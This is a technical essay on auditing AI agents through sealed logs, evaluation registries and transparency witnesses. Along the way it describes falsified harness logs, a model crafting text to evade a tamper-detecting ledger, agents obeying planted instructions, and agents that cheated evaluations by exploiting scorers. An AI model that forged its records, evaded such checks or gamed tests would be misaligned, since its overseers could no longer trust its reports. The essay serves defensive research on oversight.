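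The near-zero results for the previous Qwen release matter because quietly switching to an older version of the same model is a plausible way to save money. Doubling the number of requests to 400 did not help in that case. The test also requires the advertised model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models such as GPT-5.1.

The test would not work well through the purchasing agent itself either. One service in the trials added its own system prompt to every request, and the test flagged that service in 79 per cent of audits with short replies and 99 per cent with long ones. The supplier's agent also has a system prompt, so a laboratory would do better to send its requests directly to the model's provider.

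## Does a record that passes verification tell the whole truth?

Most of the designs above end with software reporting that a hash, signature or proof is valid. Their designers disagree about how much a buyer may conclude from that. *Auditable Agents* (2026) calls the integrity of evidence "foundational", because without it someone could silently alter every other kind of evidence about an agent. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for a sealed log with checkpoints on a blockchain, protects only the events that reach the recorder and lists completeness as a non-goal.

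Auditors of company accounts test separately for occurrence (the recorded events happened) and completeness (the accounts include every event). Accounts can fail either test even if nobody has altered them. A hash chain would not reveal that the supplier had logged an approval nobody gave, which fails the occurrence test, or had never recorded its change of 3 March, which fails the completeness test.

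### Three verdicts on a claim

Zhao's method for checking claims about agents is based on this distinction. The method requires a claim to specify four elements before anyone reads the records. The table shows these elements for Zhao's example of a firm whose agent emails documents, and for the purchasing agent.

| Element | The firm's emails | The purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: a signed-in person approves the recipient and the attachment's hash before the agent sends it outside the firm | Version 1.4.0: a person approves each order above $500 before the agent sends it |
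| Actions and period | External emails with attachments, 1 to 31 March | Orders above $500 that reach the buyer in March |
| Records and their writers | The agent's log, the authorisation server's grants, the mail gateway's deliveries | The supplier's approval log, the buyer's receipts |
| Decision rule | The three verdicts below | The same |

The auditor then returns one of three verdicts:

- Contradicted, if the records establish that at least one action broke the policy. Where the breach is a missing approval, the record that should contain the approval must be complete for the period.
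- Supported, if the evidence shows that the records captured every relevant action and that each one complied.
- Undecidable in all other cases. The auditor names the record that was missing.

Suppose the firm hands over its agent's log for March. The log is signed and hash-chained, passes verification, and lists three external emails with attachments. But the mail gateway shows four such emails from the agent's account, and the authorisation server has no grant for the fourth. The agent may have sent it by a route it does not log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao's verdict on the fourth email is therefore undecidable. The firm could resolve such a case in future by having the gateway record which program sent each message.

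Without the gateway, the auditor would have had three tidy entries and a valid signature, and no reason to ask about a fourth email.

### Why a better seal does not help

Zhao uses a simple model to prove that this problem is general. In the model, the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may leave actions out but never invents any. An independent writer, such as the mail gateway, accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party cannot change those records. A rule for reaching verdicts is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

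Now take two possible histories of the same month, in which emails a and b had approval and email c did not:

```
History 1   agent sent a, b      log contains a, b   claim true
History 2   agent sent a, b, c   log contains a, b   claim false
```

A rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict in both histories, because the log entries are the same. "Supported" would be wrong in History 2 and "contradicted" would be wrong in History 1, so a sound rule must return "undecidable" in both, which is Zhao's lemma.

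If a sealed log has identical entries in both histories, the hashes are also identical, and the signatures and checkpoints are equally valid. An outsider's checkpoint is a commitment only to the entries the firm submitted, which never included c. Hash chains, signatures and outside checkpoints on the firm's own entries therefore cannot justify the verdict "supported", even in combination or with a stronger hash function.

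Contradicting a claim takes much less evidence than confirming it. On 6 March, Zhao's agent emailed a document to a press address after a confirmation in its own chat window. The gateway logged the delivery, and the authorisation server had no grant for it. If the server's log is complete, that one email contradicts the claim for all of March, even if every other email complied.

The model's assumptions matter to a counterparty. In the email example, other teams at the same firm run the gateway and the authorisation server. That makes the records independent enough for an internal auditor who doubts the agent's team, but not for a customer who doubts the firm, because all three records come from the firm. Current guidance also often leaves logging to the operator's side. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for example, assigns it to agents' developers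 and deployers.

The rule against invented actions also works in the operator's favor. Without it, the audited party could produce more kinds of false record, so "supported" would be even harder to reach. The results describe the minimum an auditor needs, and meeting that minimum does not guarantee a verdict. Zhao constructed the email records for teaching and acknowledges that nobody has tested the method.

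### The Hearsay experiments

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the related question of who can check an agent's record afterwards. It studied the harness, the program that carries messages between a model and its tools and usually writes the only log of what happened.

They first examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. None kept one, though three had an append-only log that the framework wrote itself. A language model read the code and had to cite a file and line for each verdict. A second company's model also found no such record.

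They then added a hash chain to the coding agent aider and made it write false records as it ran. In 14 runs, it left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a statement the model had never made, that every test had passed. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs. This is expected, because a hash chain detects changes made after a record is hashed, and these records were already false by then.

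A careful reader might notice problems that the chain cannot detect. To test this, Dai and colleagues ran five harnesses on 14 coding tasks, eight of them modelled on real production failures. They altered 115 of the resulting records by removing, changing or adding one item in each, and showed the altered and original copies separately to three models and a panel of people.

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Unaltered records called altered |
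|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Sonnet performed best of these models but still missed half the alterations. Gemini caught more, but only by labelling two in five unaltered records as altered. The models understood the records well enough to name the fault the agent had been working on in 74 to 91 per cent of runs, compared with at most 17 per cent when they saw only the final code.

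All four readers noticed omissions less often than inventions. When Dai and colleagues asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Sonnet rejected all 14 records with the invented sentence. It rejected 7 of the 14 with a missing reply, but also 5 of the 13 faithful ones, a difference too small to be useful.

### Comparing two accounts

Dai and colleagues tested a remedy that adds a second log outside the harness. A harness has to call the model and act on the computer, so they recorded traffic at both points. A program then compared this outside log with the harness's own record. An entry that appeared only in the outside log had been omitted from the harness's record, and one that appeared only in the harness's record had been invented or rewritten.

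| Test | Alterations reported | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Three harnesses running GPT-5.5, rules fixed before the runs | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses, added later under the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |
| Five harnesses running DeepSeek V4 Pro, some exemptions written after seeing the records | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |

The last row is the weakest evidence. With only the exemptions that Dai and colleagues had named in advance, the program would have flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records. The first row does not have this problem and deserves the most weight.

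The comparison also exposed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, saved incomplete records on 19 of its 28 GPT-5.5 runs. It accepts one tool call at a time, so when the model sent several at once, it rejected the reply, prompted the model again and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. It did the same when a call contained an unrecognised argument. The records omitted 37 of the model's 412 tool calls, yet they looked orderly, and a hash chain over them would still have verified.

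Of 365 unaltered records from the three main sets of runs, 33 would have misled a reader, and SWE-agent accounted for nearly all of them. Even an honest operator could produce an incomplete log. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) also raises the possibility that a log nobody can alter might become incomplete under heavy load.

### Limits of the Hearsay results

All the tasks involved coding and lasted at most seven minutes, and one operator ran everything. A script made the alterations, one item at a time. A person with a motive might hide a change better, or might need to change so much that the alterations became easier to see.

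The ledger had gaps too. It did not check the prompts that a harness writes, and it could not detect changes to a run's last tool output, which never goes back to the model. One of the two alterations it missed in the GPT-5.5 runs was in that last output and changed a failed test to a passed one. In another experiment, a model that had been given the rules tried to add made-up text that would escape detection. All 65 attempts that used new text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence succeeded. A one-line repair caught every attempt in a second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 honest records from one harness.

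A harness might also give false information to both the model and the record. Dai and colleagues built one that reported failed tests as passed, so the log of model traffic contained the false results too. The other half of the ledger recorded how each test process actually ended, which exposed the false reports in all 11 runs where the harness made them.

For a buyer, the most important limit is the assumption that the operator is honest. The experiments test a dishonest harness while the operator keeps a truthful ledger. A supplier that runs both the harness and the ledger can falsify both. Dai and colleagues found a partial safeguard in the model provider's own stored copies, which matched the ledger exactly for all 708 calls in the GPT-5.5 runs. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls.

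### From logs of actions to declared permissions

Zhao's lemma still applies to a declared permission, even though the permission describes a setting and these experiments concern actions. Suppose the supplier claims that its limit stayed at $500 from February to 10 March. That may be true, or someone may have raised the limit on 3 March without recording the change, and the agent placed no large order. The registry contains the same entry with the same valid proof in both cases. A buyer who reads only the registry therefore has to answer "undecidable", and adding receipts for a few $300 orders would not change that.

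*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence that declarations and capabilities often differ. It examined 6,309 listings of agent skills on two marketplaces. A skill is a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent loads, and its author may list tools that the agent can use without asking the user. Of the 6,061 listings with a readable header, only 770 listed any tools. Of those 770 lists, 59 per cent understated what the skill's files could do, and only 22 per cent matched. Nothing checks the list against the files. Recording these lists in a public log with perfect proofs would not have made them more accurate.

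This figure is not a rate of lying, because an author can omit a capability in good faith. The field grants permission for certain tools and is not meant to list everything a skill can reach. Pandey and colleagues also relied on their own company's scanner, in which a language model infers capabilities from the files, and they have not released the underlying data. An operator that signs a $500 limit for a customer makes a far more definite promise, and nobody seems to have measured how often such promises are false.

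Reading a declaration more closely probably won't make up for missing evidence. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could spot unnecessary permissions in 1,187 agent configurations. On a scale from 0 to 1, where misses and false alarms both lower the score, the best method, a language model, scored 0.695, while flagging every permission scored 0.601. A configuration can at least suggest that a permission is excessive, but reading it can't show whether the live agent has that configuration.

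The success of the outside ledger is harder to repeat with approval limits. It worked because a harness has to call the model and use the computer to do its job. The supplier can raise an approval limit without doing either, so an outsider may have no chance to see the change unless the limit is part of a grant from someone else's authorisation server. The figure of 64 in 66 therefore can't be used to estimate how many false limits a second party would catch.

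A setting is easier to check than a past action in one respect, because it can be tested while it is in force. If orders over $500 need a person's approval, the buyer could, with the supplier's agreement, have the agent attempt a $501 order and see whether it waits for approval. The test would cover only that order at that moment, and a supplier who knew about it could have someone watching to stop the order.

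Even a true record that a person approved an action, such as a $40,000 order, has limited value because it does not show that the person understood what they were approving. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised agents that sometimes exceeded their instructions. Participants who wrote their own permission rules had approved most of the overreach that went ahead.

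### The reply from supporters of sealed logs

Supporters of sealed logs can accept all of this and still defend the seal because it stops an operator from later changing its account of events. IETF's *SCITT Architecture* (2023), an early draft of the SCITT standard, says verifiable logs make actors "more accountable for breaching their compliance promises". Kühlewind and Birkholz use such a log in their auditing architecture so that nobody can later deny that a record existed. Sharif's log format includes optional signatures for much the same purpose.

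Suppose the buyer in the April dispute has a receipt for the $40,000 order, and the receipt contains no approval. The receipt alone doesn't show a violation, so the buyer also needs a February checkpoint, held by someone other than the supplier, to prove that the supplier had declared a $500 limit. In Zhao's terms, the sealed entry fixes the policy and version, and the receipt supplies the action that breaks that policy.

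This is a good argument for why a false entry is better in a sealed registry than in an editable one, but it depends on someone discovering that the entry is false. If the agent never places a large order with anyone who keeps a receipt, the false entry does the supplier no harm. A cautious supplier can also seal a sentence too vague to contradict, such as "a person reviews larger orders". Registries could at least discourage buyers from reading too much into a valid proof by displaying "unchanged since 10 February" instead of "verified".

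### An experiment for registries

Researchers could adapt a test that Zhao outlines for the claim-checking method. Testers would plant known violations in complete sets of records, delete some fields or entries, re-sign the shortened logs, and count correct verdicts and false accusations.

To test a registry, researchers could run a few hundred purchasing agents whose real settings they control. Some agents would match their declarations throughout. Others would start with a false declaration or change their limit without adding a new entry, and some of these would never place a large order. Every registry entry would carry a valid proof. One group of checkers would see only the registry, while others would also get receipts, outside grants or hardware reports. All checkers would fix their rules in advance, as Dai and colleagues did for the GPT-5.5 runs. The lemma implies that checkers with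 the registry alone cannot soundly confirm a single limit. The experiment would measure how many false limits checkers catch with each additional record, how soon they catch them, and how many honest operators they wrongly accuse.

That would still leave open whether sealing makes operators more truthful, as the reply assumes. To test this, researchers could randomly assign real operators to a sealed registry or an ordinary editable one, then inspect their live settings six months later. If one in five declarations in the editable registry were wrong and sealing halved that rate, the study would need about 200 operators in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Recruitment would be the main difficulty, since the operators most willing to be inspected are probably those whose declarations are already accurate.

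## Can an evaluation history leave out bad results?

A supplier can mislead a buyer with a genuine score by running the planted-instruction test several times and logging only the best result. Every signature and proof will still verify. Even a test run in protected hardware proves only that the logged run took place, so the supplier could still have left out other runs.

Repetition alone can make a bad agent look good. An agent with a 20 per cent chance of passing a test has an 89 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten tries, because the chance of failing all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. If the purchasing agent really obeys 3 per cent of planted instructions, twice the declared rate, it has about a 15 per cent chance of obeying three or fewer in a run of 200 attempts. Over ten runs, the chance of at least one result that good is 80 per cent.

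### Private tests on a public leaderboard

The best-documented case of leaving out bad results concerns Chatbot Arena, a website that scores models by having people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that a few companies could test many unreleased versions of a model on the site and publish only the score of the one they chose. Between January and March 2025, they counted 10 private versions from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models. Meta had 16 more on the site's leaderboard for models that handle images.

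To see how much a company could gain by publishing only its best score, researchers submitted two identical copies of a small model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap was well within chance, but a company could have published the higher score and withdrawn the other. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. The simulations in the paper are harder to use because the reported gain is about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage but about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

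Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. The research team never saw the private versions' scores, so it couldn't measure how much Meta or Google had gained. The researchers want the site to publish every score permanently, though they accept that companies have good reasons to test models anonymously before release. Chatbot Arena's organisers disputed the paper, arguing that it made no sense to show scores for models the public could not use. That is a fair argument for a leaderboard, whose readers are choosing between available models, but a weaker one for a safety record, because a buyer needs to know about the failures to interpret a pass.

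Recent system cards (the documents that large developers publish with new models) also contain very little information about whether the developer ran other tests and left them out, according to *PREP-Eval* by Carro, Burnell and colleagues.

### Logging the plan before the run

The usual remedy is to register the test in advance. Carro and colleagues propose a protocol in which evaluators register their plan before they begin, then document and justify any departure from it. *Aegix Pulse* (2026) describes a small example in which the developers fixed the data, scoring rules and stopping criteria before the formal test, limited how often they could modify the system, and kept every failed attempt. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), advance registration is still voluntary in AI research, where publication venues do not require it.

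In a registry, the plan would be a log entry of its own. An invented one for the purchasing agent might read:

```
plan logged      2 February
agent            hash of the manifest for version 1.4.0
test             planted instructions, version 2.3
  contents       hash of the instructions and a secret value
runs             one run of 200 attempts
pass rule        the agent obeys 4 or fewer
exclusions       only attempts that the laboratory's equipment interrupts
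publication      score in full, report as a hash
result due       9 February
signed           by the supplier and the testing laboratory
```

The result must refer to this plan. If no result appears by 9 February, anyone reading the log can see that it is missing and ask why. The supplier must then explain, though it may have a good reason. Fixing the number of attempts prevents the supplier from stopping when the score looks good, and the exclusion rule prevents it from discarding unfavourable attempts afterwards.

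*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends also registering the types of harm under test and the failure rate the test can detect. The detectable rate matters for the purchasing agent because 3 failures in 200 is consistent with a true failure rate of about 0.3 to 4.3 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval). So one run, even an honest one, cannot establish that the agent meets the buyer's limit of 2 per cent.

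The hash in the plan commits the laboratory to the instructions without revealing them. When the laboratory retires that version of the test, it publishes the instructions and the secret value, and anyone can check that it used the instructions it committed to in February. Until then, buyers have to trust the laboratory's judgement that the test was good.

A supplier may also want to hide the plan, for example to keep an unreleased agent secret from competitors. It could log a hash of the plan, but the supplier's name and the due date must stay readable. Otherwise it could log hashes of several plans with different pass rules and reveal only the plan that suited the result.

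### Rehearsing in private

Under this scheme, the supplier can still test its agent privately as often as it likes and register a plan once it expects to pass. This does limited damage if the registered run uses new questions, because a lucky private pass doesn't improve the agent's chance of passing again. If an agent with a 20 per cent chance of passing happens to pass on its fifth private try, its chance in the registered run is still only 20 per cent.

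Any change the supplier has made in the meantime does carry over. The change may have made the agent safer, which is what the buyer wants, or only tuned it to the particular questions. Using new questions for each registered run makes such tuning much harder. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* suggests that independent bodies keep such questions under controlled access.

A supplier can also use rehearsals to learn which tests to avoid. If its agent does badly when testers hide instructions in spreadsheets, the supplier can decide not to register that test. A log can't include a test that nobody planned, so the buyer, or a marketplace acting for many buyers, has to specify which tests it requires. A supplier could also register the same agent under several names and advertise only the one that passed, which is a reason to list plans by company as well as by agent.

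### What happened when clinical trials registered

Medical researchers have far more experience of registering studies. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8 per cent) published from 2000 onwards. All the later trials were registered in the public database ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

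Registration requires researchers to declare their main outcome in advance, so they can't measure many things and then pick whichever improved. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If their researchers had been free to choose a main outcome afterwards, the success rate might have been close to what it was before 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show that registration caused the fall. Trials used placebos about as often in both periods, so tougher comparisons are an unlikely explanation. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and the institute had become more involved in running its trials. Because the unregistered and registered trials split exactly at 2000, the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around then. Also, by the paper's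 dates, 12 of the 25 registered trials were first funded before the 1997 law that created the database, so they probably registered partway through.

Other evidence is less encouraging. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin* found significant main results in 52.7 per cent of registered acupuncture trials and 55.9 per cent of unregistered ones, which is no real difference. Registered trials may differ from unregistered ones in other ways, so this doesn't settle the matter either. The case for registering AI evaluations therefore rests more on how repeated tries raise the chance of a good result than on evidence from medical trials.

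Medicine shows how registration can fail in practice. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* covers 362 trials in gastroenterology and hepatology. Of these, 312 were registered, but 63 of the 312 were registered retrospectively. Rasmussen, Lee and Bero (2009) found in *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* that most of the registered cancer trials they examined were still unpublished. An agent registry could prevent late registration automatically by rejecting any result that doesn't cite an earlier plan. It couldn't force anyone to report a result, so buyers would have to treat an overdue result as a failure.

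### Who writes the entry

| Writer | What it could leave out | A partial safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | Any test it runs on its own machines | Buyers count only results that an outsider has signed |
| An outside laboratory | Results that its contract with the operator forbids it to publish | The laboratory logs every plan before it starts work |
| A test host, which runs one test for many companies | Scores that it lets companies withdraw | A public rule that every score stays |

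The operator pays the laboratory, which gives the laboratory a reason not to disclose bad results. A host has less reason to favour any one company, but one host, Chatbot Arena, still let companies choose which scores to publish.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) now runs a stricter service, the *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* programme. Developers submit models, and NIST tests them on unseen data and publishes the results. NIST scheduled testing to begin in summer 2026 and says the programme launched with three tests and results from a single model. The tests cover quantum devices, genetic data and events in videos, so the programme can't yet help a buyer who is worried about planted instructions.

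An evaluator may also have agreed not to publish its results, sometimes with good reason, since a full report might show attackers which instructions work. The evaluator can still log that it completed the test, along with a hash computed from the report and a secret value. A buyer who later receives both in confidence can check that the report is the original. But the plan has to specify in advance what will stay confidential, or the supplier could publish good scores and classify bad ones as sensitive.

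### What an entry should name

*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a July draft from NIST, offers a template for documenting AI models. The default version of the template covers much of what an evaluation entry needs, but little of it is compulsory.

| What a buyer needs to know | What the draft asks for |
|---|---|
| Exactly what the evaluator tested | A version identifier (recommended if outsiders can use the model) and a cryptographic signature (optional) |
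| Which test data it used | A reference to the dataset's documentation (recommended), which may include signed hashes |
| Who ran the test | Details of any outside evaluation (optional) |
| The score and its uncertainty | The score (recommended) and measures of uncertainty (optional) |
| Whether anyone has corrected the document | A version identifier for the document itself (required) |
| Which planned tests have no result | No field |

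The template covers only models. It has no set fields for an agent's tools or approval rules, because NIST judged methods for documenting whole systems less mature and left them to future work.

A second draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), does cover agents. It sets out four stages for designing an assessment to suit an organisation's own aims, so two suppliers could follow it and produce scores that a buyer can't compare.

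A total can also hide a bad result. Zhao recommends asking for scores from each source of test data and comparing each with a trivial method. One detector of excessive permissions scored 0.654 overall, but between 0.411 and 0.961 on individual sources. On two of the six sources, it did slightly worse than a rule that flagged everything. Similarly, if only 20 of the purchasing agent's 200 planted instructions had been in invoices, and all three successful ones were among them, the agent would have failed 15 per cent of the invoice tests. That figure would matter most if the agent mainly read invoices.

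### Corrections, withdrawn tests and expiry

A score reported in good faith can turn out to be wrong. When NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation searched the logs of its own agent evaluations, it found several cases in which agents had cheated by obtaining the solutions or exploiting the scoring program. A laboratory that discovers a wrong score should add a new entry that identifies the old one, explains the error and gives the corrected score. The old entry stays in the log, and the registry shows the two together.

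If a test is faulty or its questions leak, the laboratory should withdraw that version of the test for every agent at once. Case-by-case withdrawals would invite requests from operators whose agents had scored badly. The laboratory should also make every withdrawal public. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena had effectively retired 205 of its 243 public models without notice, while its official list of retired models contained 47.

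Scores also go out of date. The manifest hash changes when the supplier changes the agent, but not when a provider changes the model behind its interface, so each result also needs an expiry date.

### The 3-in-200 score after a model update

If the supplier moves the purchasing agent to a newer model in May and labels it version 1.6.0, the manifest's hash changes. The registry should then show 3 in 200 as the score of version 1.4.0 and mark version 1.6.0 as untested. The February result is still useful in a dispute about an order from March, when the old model was running.

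The supplier then registers new tests with the same pass rule of 4 or fewer and new planted instructions each time. By June the buyer might find this history:

| Agent version | Test | Plan logged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4.0 | Planted instructions | 2 February | 3 of 200 |
| 1.6.0 | Planted instructions | 11 May | 11 of 200 |
| 1.6.1, with a rewritten system prompt | Planted instructions | 20 May | 4 of 200 |
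| 1.6.1 | Instructions hidden in spreadsheets | 22 May | None, due 29 May |

If the supplier had logged only its passes, the buyer would have seen 3 and then 4, and concluded that the new model had made little difference. The full history includes a failure, a repair and an overdue result. The repair may well have worked, but 4 in 200 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 5 per cent. The buyer could reasonably ask for a longer run and the spreadsheet result before letting the agent order again.

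## Does everyone see the same log, and does anyone check it?

The June history would protect the buyer only if the registry showed every reader the same entries and someone read them. Certificate logs have been public for more than a decade, but even a company that runs some of them has failed to notice entries about its own service.

### Twelve certificates that Cloudflare missed

Cloudflare runs a free service at 1.1.1.1 that translates domain names into network addresses for millions of devices. Devices that encrypt these lookups check a certificate for that address. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that Fina CA, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve such certificates without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina said it was testing its systems and there was an error in entering the addresses.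 It revoked some within minutes, but three, including one from May 2025, stayed valid until 4 September 2025.

The certificates were in the public logs, and Cloudflare runs both logs and a monitor that warns customers about unexpected certificates. But Cloudflare learned of these certificates from outsiders, more than 18 months after the first was issued. Someone posted about one of them on Hacker News on 1 September. Two reports arrived through Cloudflare's bug-reporting programme over the next two days, but staff misjudged them and began investigating only after a message appeared on a public mailing list.

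Cloudflare admitted three failures in its monitoring:

- Its monitor did not send alerts for certificates that name a network address instead of a domain.
- It had not set up enough filtering, and it manages so many names and certificates that staff could not review them all by hand.
- Because the alerts were so noisy, it had not switched them on for all its domains.

It also called the detection "a lucky one". Browsers require proof of logging, but most of the software that performs these lookups does not, so an unlogged certificate would have worked just as well. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. Chrome, Firefox, Apple and Android did not trust Fina by default, but Microsoft did.

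### Does publication deter quiet changes?

The case started an argument about what public logs achieve when nobody reads them properly. The security blog Unmitigated Risk (2025) agreed that monitoring had failed, but pointed out that nobody knows how many attackers gave up because a log would have recorded their activity. Valsorda writes in *Building a Transparent Keyserver* that "tlogs are useless without monitoring." Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* compares a log to a shop's security cameras. If nobody watches the footage, theft can continue indefinitely, and the recording only helps to reconstruct it afterwards.

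Neither side offers a measurement, and the Fina case can't show whether fear of exposure deters wrongdoing, because the certificates were apparently issued by mistake. The case is better evidence about detection, which took a year and a half even at a company well placed to notice them.

The deterrent for a dishonest supplier is the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty. A permanent signed entry raises both, since a reader can find it years later. But if a supplier publishes several small changes and nobody asks about them, it has little reason to fear publishing a large one. Unmitigated Risk warns that attackers can similarly search certificate logs for authorities that often make mistakes, then target them. Publication alone probably deters some operators, but a registry shouldn't rely on it.

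### The work of reading a registry

A buyer that deals with 40 agents, each with two new versions a month, would receive 960 alerts a year, nearly all about routine updates. Staff who approve the first few hundred without finding anything wrong will probably approve the one that raises a limit to $50,000.

The buyer therefore needs software that compares each new declaration with the last one and alerts a person only if, for example, the approval limit rises, the agent gains a tool or an evaluation no longer matches the settings. The software must be able to read those fields, so if the registry holds only a hash of the settings, the supplier has to send the settings file each time. The alert rules also need to cover unusual cases, which Cloudflare's did not. For example, software that watches the approval limit might miss a new rule that exempts a whole category of orders from approval.

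Agent Name Service's integrity monitor checks that published documents match the log, but not whether a change is acceptable to a particular buyer. Outsiders can do some of the checking, though. Anyone can check that Go's log never lists two hashes for the same version of a module, and Transparency.dev publishes a program that does so. A similar program for agents could look for version numbers with two different settings hashes, or evaluation plans whose results are overdue.

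Such a program has to download every entry. The company that runs a log can offer a search page, but with an ordinary log it cannot prove that the results are complete. A monitor that relied on the search page could miss an entry the company wanted to hide.

### Two versions of one log

Even a diligent reader can be misled if the log's operator keeps a separate history for that reader. Suppose the supplier's insurer insists that the supplier register its $50,000 limit, and the company that runs the log agrees to hide the entry from the buyer. The two readers then receive the following (the short hashes are invented):

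| | Buyer | Insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Entries 1 to 7 | Identical | Identical |
| Entry 8 | Another company's software update | The supplier's new limit of $50,000 |
| Signed checkpoint | Size 8, top hash 91c7 | Size 8, top hash d03e |

This is a split view. Each reader receives valid inclusion proofs and a valid consistency proof from the seven-entry log to the eight-entry one, so neither can detect the deception alone.

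If the buyer and the insurer compare checkpoints, they will find two different top hashes for the same log size, both signed with the log's key. Anyone can verify that contradiction, so the buyer and the insurer can publish it as proof of misconduct. If one of them has a later checkpoint, they can ask the log's operator for a consistency proof between the two checkpoints, which the operator can't produce.

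### Comparing checkpoints

The difficulty is getting the two readers to compare checkpoints. In *Key Transparency Architecture*, an Internet-Draft about logs for messaging apps, McMillion (2026) notes that even a very limited channel is enough, such as one phone scanning a code from another. But every reader must be connected to every other, directly or through other readers. If buyers compare checkpoints only with other buyers, and insurers only with other insurers, the log's operator can show each group a different history without being detected.

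A reader can also check alone by asking for the checkpoint again through an anonymous connection. If the operator is keeping two histories and can't tell who is asking, it has to guess which one to send. With a 50% chance of guessing right each time, it would have about one chance in a thousand of passing ten such checks.

Researchers are still looking for ways to avoid relying on outside auditors. According to *Fortress* (2026), *Consistency-or-Die* picks a small random committee of users to endorse each new state of the log and initially keeps the members' identities secret. *Fortress* relies on social connections among users. These methods suit messaging apps with many users better than a registry where a supplier may have a dozen customers.

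Browsers offer another way to compare what users see. Google audits some of the certificate timestamps that Chrome receives, so it has evidence from many users' machines of what the logs have promised to publish. According to Acer, Chrome's engineers investigate incidents from these audits, among other sources, and aim to respond within 24 hours. If many buyers ran a marketplace's software, the marketplace could collect their checkpoints in the same way, but it would learn which logs each buyer used.

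### How many witnesses must be honest?

Witnesses make the comparison before a reader relies on the checkpoint. A witness stores the latest checkpoint it has countersigned for each log. When the log's operator submits a new one with a consistency proof, the witness checks the proof, countersigns the new checkpoint and replaces the stored copy. The specification *tlog witness* forbids a countersignature if the proof fails, or if the new checkpoint has the same size as the stored one but a different top hash. In the example, a witness that had countersigned d03e would refuse to countersign 91c7, so the buyer's checkpoint would lack its signature.

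The witness has little work to do because it never reads the entries. Its signature therefore doesn't show whether the recorded $500 limit is correct.

A countersignature also gives little assurance if the witness has not seen the log before, because the witness has no earlier checkpoint to compare with the new one. Renaming a log or deleting the witness's stored data is enough to create this situation. Independent reviewers found that the 1F916 Protocol Project's software did not account for this case, and the project's Agent Record format now forbids software to count such signatures.

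One honest witness is enough to show that the history it has seen has only grown. To rule out a split view, the buyer and the monitors must have at least one honest witness in common. Suppose there are n witnesses, the buyer requires k countersignatures and the monitors require m. At least k + m − n witnesses must then have signed both checkpoints. Honest witnesses never sign conflicting checkpoints, so that is also the smallest number of dishonest witnesses that a split view needs:

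| Buyer requires | Monitors require | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 |
| 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | None |
| 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 1 |
| 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 4 |

In the first row, the log's operator sends one history to honest witness A and another to honest witness B, and persuades witness C to sign both. In the third row, the operator needs no accomplice because it can send the two histories to separate groups of honest witnesses. Valsorda warns about this case and says monitors would need signatures from at least eight of the ten. McMillion requires at least a majority when several outside parties jointly approve a messaging log, but with three parties, two majorities may have only one party in common.

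Valsorda's example, a small directory of encryption keys, requires signatures from two of three witnesses. Valsorda describes it as safe unless a quorum of witnesses colludes with the log, which is true if monitors collect all three signatures. But the example's monitoring software accepts any two, so a dishonest log needs the help of only one witness to show users and monitors different versions. The witnesses could still expose the fraud later by publishing the checkpoints they had signed.

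### Witnesses in operation

The Witness Network keeps public lists of logs, and participating witnesses add the listed logs automatically. Valsorda chose three witnesses from the network, run by a team at Google, the privacy company Mullvad and Valsorda's own organisation, Geomys. Collecting their signatures added less than a second to each update.

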